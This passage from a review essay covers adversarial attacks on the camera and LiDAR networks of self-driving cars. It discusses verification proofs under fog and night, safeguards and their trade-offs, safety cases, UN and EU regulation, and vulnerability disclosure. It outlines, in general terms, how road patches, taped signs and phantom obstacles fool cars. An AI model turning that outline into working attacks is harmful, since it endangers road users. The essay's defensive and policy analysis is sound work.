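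In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) derived their steering tolerance from the car's movement instead. They trained small networks of 5,152 to 101,888 units to steer at 20 miles per hour in CARLA. At that speed, a steering error that lasts 1.85 seconds must stay below 0.84 degrees at the front wheels for the car to stay in its lane. The tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed, so at 45 miles per hour it would be only about 0.17 degrees.

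Their proofs cover weather and light. For each of many positions along a road, the team rendered one clear image and one with fog, night or low sun, and blended the two:

x(s) = clear image + s × (other image - clear image), with s between 0 and 1

This leaves one unknown number per position. The team then used bound propagation to calculate how far any blend could move the steering, and averaged the results over the whole route. The table compares the proofs with simulated drives.

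| Road and training images | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Proved, stayed in lane | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane |
| Highway, all conditions | Proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane |
| City road, clear only | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane |
| City road, all conditions | Not proved, stayed in lane | Not proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane |

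The car stayed in its lane in every case with a proof. It also stayed in its lane in two cases without one, but in both the network failed a stricter test, in which the fog or darkness could vary from one position to the next.

On the city road, the network trained only on clear images would have passed a check at full strength in both fog and low sun. In fog, its average steering error was 0.69 of the tolerance at full strength but 1.01 at a strength of 0.41. In low sun, the error was 0.37 at full strength but 1.87 at a strength of 0.60. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the car's leaving its lane in both conditions to this weakness at medium strength. But the simulated drives used full strength, so the weakness can't fully explain the result. Averaging over the route may have hidden a large error on one bend, which would be enough for an attack to succeed.

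These proofs don't cover attacks that change individual pixels. The highway networks have 7,056 input values, and varying each one separately would produce much wider ranges than varying a single blend. Ghalan and colleagues think limits on individual pixels are uninformative about weather because they allow images that no camera could record. An attacker inside the car's computer could still produce those images. Building driving networks that are easy to verify is still an open problem, according to *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), and a proof for a planner with billions of parameters is much further away.

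### Safeguards in the rest of the car

A car can also limit the damage after its network has made an error. A cap on the steering rate protects against a single bad frame but not a sustained attack. Interfuser's safety controller reduced the harm but made the driving overcautious.

Sato and colleagues suggest comparing the detected lane lines with a detailed map, which could reveal a false line. But the two also disagree when the car misjudges its own position or the network makes an ordinary mistake. If the car accepted differences of up to 0.3 metres to avoid false alarms, a patch that shifted the path by slightly less would pass the check. The car would stay in its lane on a highway, but 0.285 metres is enough to leave the lane on a narrow local road. Maps also need constant updating, and at the time of the study, driver-assistance systems generally didn't use them for this purpose. Tesla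 rejected the approach as not scalable.

LiDAR can detect lane lines from the way paint reflects its pulses, but in 2020 Sato and colleagues put the price at $4,000 or more per sensor. This defence is untested, like many of the fusion defences that Khan and colleagues review.

Some safeguards protect against one attack but help another. A car that remembers traffic signs is harder to fool by hiding a sign but easier to fool with a fake one. If a car brakes only for objects that two sensors both detect, it is harder to create a phantom obstacle but easier to hide a real pedestrian. The attacks that Wang and colleagues tested against sign memory had low success rates, but they were not designed to defeat it. An attacker who knew about the memory could optimise the adversarial pattern for the distance at which the pattern works worst, which might raise the success rate.

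An attack detector creates the same kind of problem if the car stops at every alarm. An attacker can then block traffic with any pattern that sets off the detector, without having to fool the driving network.

The car also needs a safe way to drive once it stops relying on its camera. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller that parks the car, but leave this to future work. Braking gently from 45 miles per hour at 3 metres per second squared takes 6.7 seconds and 67 metres, and the car has to steer the whole way. It could follow the last path it planned before the alarm, but a three-second path would run out before the car stopped. A separate camera or LiDAR would be a better guide for steering, if the attack hasn't affected it too. Slowing down also helps, because at half the speed a car can tolerate four times the steering error for the same length of time.

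### Keeping the model secret

Deng and colleagues recommend keeping a network's design and settings confidential because their attacks succeeded about 98 percent of the time on a known network (apart from the gradient-sign attack) but only 4 percent on an unknown one. They add that attackers can extract information from a deployed model, so secrecy also needs technical protection.

Even a small chance of a leak makes secrecy less effective. The attack succeeds 98 percent of the time if the attacker has the network and 4 percent if not, so a 10 percent chance of obtaining it raises the overall success rate from 4 percent to about 13 percent (0.1 × 98 + 0.9 × 4). Such a leak is realistic, since Tencent Keen Security Lab has broken into Tesla's Autopilot computer and OpenPilot's code is public.

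Keeping a model secret also protects less against visible patterns than against faint perturbations. Sato and colleagues' road patch often worked on versions of OpenPilot it wasn't made for, and the DiffSign pictures and McAfee's strip of tape both fooled commercial cars even though the attackers had no access to the cars' neural networks.

Deng and colleagues also suggest using more complex networks and running parts of them on roadside computers or in the cloud when the car's own computer is not powerful enough. The steering would then depend on a wireless connection, which adds delay and gives attackers another target. The evidence that complexity helps is also mixed, since feature squeezing was less effective at detecting attacks on VGG16, the largest of their three networks, than on the other two.

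Keeping the weights secret from everyone would also prevent outsiders from checking the defences. Bound propagation needs the weights, and a realistic adaptive attack is much easier to build with them. As Ghalan and colleagues point out, a manufacturer can give the weights to an independent assessor without publishing them.

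## What the evidence asks of those who deploy and regulate such cars

An independent assessor who has a network's weights still needs a specific claim to check. Regulators increasingly expect manufacturers of driverless cars to provide one in a safety case, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as a document of claims, arguments and evidence that a car is safe enough.

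### Claims that a test can refute

A claim that a car resists attacks on its cameras can be tested only if it specifies the threat model and a limit on the harm. For example, a manufacturer might claim that an attacker with the network's weights and a week of computing time can't design a roadside pattern of up to two square metres that moves the car more than 0.3 metres off its path at 45 miles per hour. The manufacturer should also list the attacks it has left out, such as lasers aimed at the LiDAR, and give its reasons.

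The limit should refer to an outcome on the road, because single-frame success rates can mislead engineers about what matters. Wang and colleagues found that some design features of earlier sign attacks seemed to raise the success rate by more than 20 percent, but added only about 1 percent once the calculation included the cars' memory for signs. A defence could likewise do well on single frames but make little difference in traffic.

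For lane keeping, the relevant outcome is how far the car moves sideways before a driver could react. For braking, it is the speed at impact, and for a stop sign, it is how far away the sign is when the car detects it. To cover diversion attacks, a robotaxi operator should also measure how far the car strays from its booked route.

A few failed attacks prove little. If an attack fails in all of n independent runs, its true success rate could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as the p that solves:

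(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a car passes every test run, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 63 percent after three runs, about 10 percent after 30 and 1 percent after 300. Hundreds of runs are practical only in simulation, so the manufacturer also needs track tests to show that its simulator predicts what a real car does.

An average over many attacks can hide a serious weakness. In the test of four commercial cars, only 2 of 30 combinations worked, but both worked every time. An attacker who can rent the same model will try several patterns and keep the best one, so a safety case should report the most successful attack as well as the average.

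Testers should attack the complete car in closed loop, with its controller, memory and defences running, and they should know how the defences work. They also need to repeat the tests after each major update, because a new network may resist the old patterns and fail on different ones.

A second sensor counts as independent only if an attack on the first doesn't affect it and the software lets it overrule the first. The Toyota's lane-departure warning in the road-patch study was not independent. Engineers can test for independence by feeding one sensor entirely false data and measuring whether the car still stays in its lane.

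### The safe stop as a target

A driverless car that can no longer rely on its sensors has to bring itself to a safe state. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security tests, explains that the new UN rules distinguish between systems that can ask a person to take over and systems that can't. If a person is supposed to take over but doesn't respond, the car must stop safely by itself.

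Since an attacker can also exploit the safe stop, the safety case should identify the easiest way to trigger one, where the car would come to rest, and how long an attacker could keep it there. In the LiDAR experiment with a false wall, the car remained stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

Even with no attackers, an attack detector that mistakenly stops a car just once in 1,000 hours of driving would cause ten needless stops a day across a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each drive ten hours a day. According to Consumer Reports (2026), under the draft UN rules a self-driving car is also expected to avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic, so stopping at every suspected attack isn't acceptable.

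A graded response to an alarm would give an attacker less power. The car could first slow down and rely more on its other sensors, then leave the traffic lane, and stop in the lane only as a last resort. If several cars in a fleet raise an alarm at the same spot, the operator can reroute the others and have someone inspect the roadside.

### With and without a driver

Manufacturers of supervised driver-assistance systems often describe the driver as the safeguard. Relying on the driver is reasonable for slow attacks, such as one that gradually reduces the car's speed, but much less so for steering attacks as fast as the simulated road patches. Tests should compare how long the car takes to leave its lane with the full range of driver reaction times, including those of drivers who have looked away.

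A driverless car lacks this safeguard, and remote staff react too slowly to correct a sudden swerve. Its safety case must therefore show that the car's own checks work when the main network's output is completely wrong.

The new UN rules on automated driving begin at Level 3, where the driver may stop watching the road. Most published attacks on cars on sale involve Level 2 driver assistance, which comes under separate rules.

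### What cybersecurity law requires

UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, covers both kinds of car. It applies in the EU, Japan and elsewhere, but not in the United States. The consolidated text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), requires manufacturers to hold a certificate, valid for at most three years, for their cybersecurity management, and to assess the risks to each vehicle type exhaustively.

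An annex lists 67 examples of attacks that the assessment must consider. Nearly all concern conventional hacking, such as malicious messages on the CAN bus or tampering with software updates. Only two mention sensors. One is interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors", which could cover a laser aimed at a LiDAR. The other is physical manipulation of hardware, including the information a sensor collects, and the annex gives the example of a magnet placed near a gearbox sensor. No entry mentions adversarial examples or misleading patterns on signs and roads.

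Manufacturers must also assess any other relevant risk, so the omission doesn't exempt them. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles and their functions from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A manufacturer could argue that a patch on the asphalt doesn't threaten any component, because the camera works properly and records the patch correctly. An authority could reply that the patch disables a function of the vehicle. The regulators could settle this by adding an entry to the annex.

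The countermeasures in the annex are also poorly suited to these attacks. Against interference with sensors, it prescribes security controls for systems with remote access, which wouldn't stop a laser. It does suggest comparing data from several sources to counter manipulated sensor data, but under a different heading. If a listed measure isn't sufficient, the manufacturer must find another.

UNECE requires the manufacturer to carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" but does not specify which tests. The approval authority then tests a sample of the security measures, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer's assessment rates as high. A manufacturer that rates altered signs as a low risk may never have to show an authority how its cars respond to them.

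Authorities could change this without amending the regulation. Each must tell the others what methods and minimum performance levels it uses, and the others can object. If they can't settle an objection, a UN working party agrees on an interpretation that all must follow. If one authority began testing cars with printed signs, the practice could spread this way.

The regulation also names ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 21448 as examples of what an authority's staff should know. ISO/SAE 21434 covers managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, such as when a camera can't make out lane lines in low sun. A road patch falls under both because an attacker uses it to exploit a limitation of the network. If separate teams apply the two standards, each may assume the other has covered such attacks. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024,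 adds guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles. All three mainly describe how to organise the work and don't set a pass mark for a given attack.

### Rules for cars that drive themselves

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving, in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that other countries, such as the United States, China and Canada, can turn into national law.

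In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but the treaty procedure for No. 185 takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft takes effect only if no more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it is not yet in force in December 2026.

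Both versions require the car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system and a safety case, and must monitor its cars after sale. The car must record safety-relevant data. Japan's representative said that the drafts rely more on these measures than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

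This approach has an advantage for adversarial attacks, because if regulators published a fixed set of test patterns, manufacturers could train their networks on exactly those patterns and remain vulnerable to new ones. But without fixed tests, the result depends on how critically the authority reads the safety case. Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if no independent party assesses them.

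Companies and regulators could also compare these cars with human drivers. A competent driver correctly reads a speed limit sign with a strip of tape on it and ignores a dirty patch on the road. A car that fails in these situations performs worse than that driver, whether the cause is an attack or ordinary wear.

Guidance on applying the rules could address attacks more directly. It was due for further revision in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). One proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would require manufacturers to report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit. A printed sign doesn't threaten a control unit, so manufacturers might conclude that they needn't report it under this heading. The regulators also plan at least two rounds of amendments to the rules themselves,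 with final drafts due by January 2029.

The EU already has its own approval rules for automated driving, published on EUR-Lex. They cover safety management, traffic scenarios, the assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept and reports on cars in use.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, explicitly requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. However, Article 2 excludes vehicles under type approval from most of the Act, including this requirement. The European Commission must instead take such requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules that concern AI.

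In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the safety regulator, NHTSA, mostly intervenes after the cars are on the road. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says the agency has begun work on performance requirements for automated driving. For now, it relies mainly on exemptions from existing standards and on mandatory crash reports, which also cover some driver-assistance systems.

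Consumer Reports wants those reports to state whether a system failed, whether remote staff were involved and how many miles the fleet had driven. Asking about signs of sensor interference as well would help investigators distinguish attacks from ordinary errors. In the organisation's December 2024 survey, 79 percent of US adults supported a "vision test" to check that self-driving cars detect people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver. The test could include altered signs and projected images.

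China's mandatory cybersecurity standard for vehicles, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new models since January 2026 and includes test methods. China's representative told the UN working party that the national regulation on automated driving builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions.

### Reporting a flaw and fixing it

Wang and colleagues told the manufacturer of the one vulnerable car about the two attacks that worked. Their agreement with the companies barred them from saying publicly which car was which. They tested four of the five models they list: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

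There is a good reason for keeping the models' names secret, since the attack needs only a printed pattern on a stop sign and owners couldn't repair a vulnerable car themselves. But the secrecy leaves owners of all five models unsure whether their cars are vulnerable, and other researchers can't check whether an update solved the problem. It also denies credit to the manufacturers whose cars resisted every attack. Software researchers often handle this conflict by publishing after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. Car researchers could wait longer before publishing the names, but give them to the approval authority at once.

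Reporting a vulnerability doesn't always lead to a fix, as McAfee's work on the taped sign showed. In countries that apply Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer has less freedom in how it responds. It must monitor for new vulnerabilities, respond within a "reasonable timeframe" to those that require it, and report to the authority at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its defences still work.

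A recall can deliver a software fix to a large number of cars. In 2015, the security researchers Miller and Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee's brakes and steering from several kilometres away. McLachlan et al. recount that Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles to update their software. In the EU and other places that apply UN Regulation No. 156, manufacturers also need an approved process for managing updates. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the approval as based on audits.

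Repairing a neural network is harder than closing a security hole like the one Miller and Valasek exploited. Retraining may teach the network to handle the reported pattern but leave it vulnerable to a slightly different one. It also changes how the network responds to every other image, so the manufacturer has to repeat its ordinary safety tests. Some weaknesses are in the hardware. For example, a software update can't add pulse fingerprinting to an old LiDAR if its electronics don't support it.

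In the US, NHTSA can act against a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, but it is unclear whether a car has a defect if it works normally until a stranger alters a sign. The case for calling this a defect would be stronger if ordinary dirt or damage caused the same error.

### How urgent is the problem?

Khan and colleagues call attacks that coordinate false signals to several sensors "a practical and significant threat", citing the growing number of driverless taxis, buses and trucks.

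The best argument for urgency is that attacks can spread quickly. Thousands of cars may run the same network, so a pattern that fools one may fool them all, and anyone can copy a printed pattern once it is public. A weakness in the sensors or the basic design is slow to remove because cars stay on the road for many years. Waiting for the first serious incident could therefore leave a large fleet exposed with no quick fix.

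Those who give attacks a lower priority can point out that ordinary errors have already caused harm, as in the Tesla crashes with parked emergency vehicles, while no evasion attack has been confirmed to have caused a crash on a public road. Conventional hacking also gives a criminal more control for less effort. The Jeep attack worked from kilometres away and gave direct control of the brakes, whereas someone with a printed patch has to go to a particular road and wait for a vulnerable car. Money spent on defending against rare attacks can't be spent on fixing errors that occur every day. McLachlan et al. also describe how the media eagerly covered security research with alarming headlines, which can distort priorities.

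The two sides differ mainly in how they expect the number of attacks to change. Ordinary failures occur at a fairly steady rate per mile, so a manufacturer can track whether that rate is falling. The number of attacks depends on people's decisions, and it could rise from almost nothing within weeks if someone published a cheap method that worked. A record without attacks is therefore weaker evidence about the next year than a record with few ordinary failures.

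Many of the measures that prevent ordinary errors also protect against attacks. A car that correctly handles flashing lights, worn lane lines and striped fences is also harder to attack with them, and a separate check on the planned path catches errors whatever their cause. Digital security protects the brakes and steering as well as the network's weights. On current evidence, these measures should come first.

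The measures that help only against deliberate attacks are adaptive tests, checks on whether strangers can trigger a stop, and records that would reveal interference. They cost little compared with developing a self-driving car, and robotaxi companies have the most reason to pay for them because their cars have no driver to correct a mistake. They are also cheaper to adopt before a fleet grows, while the company can still change the sensors.
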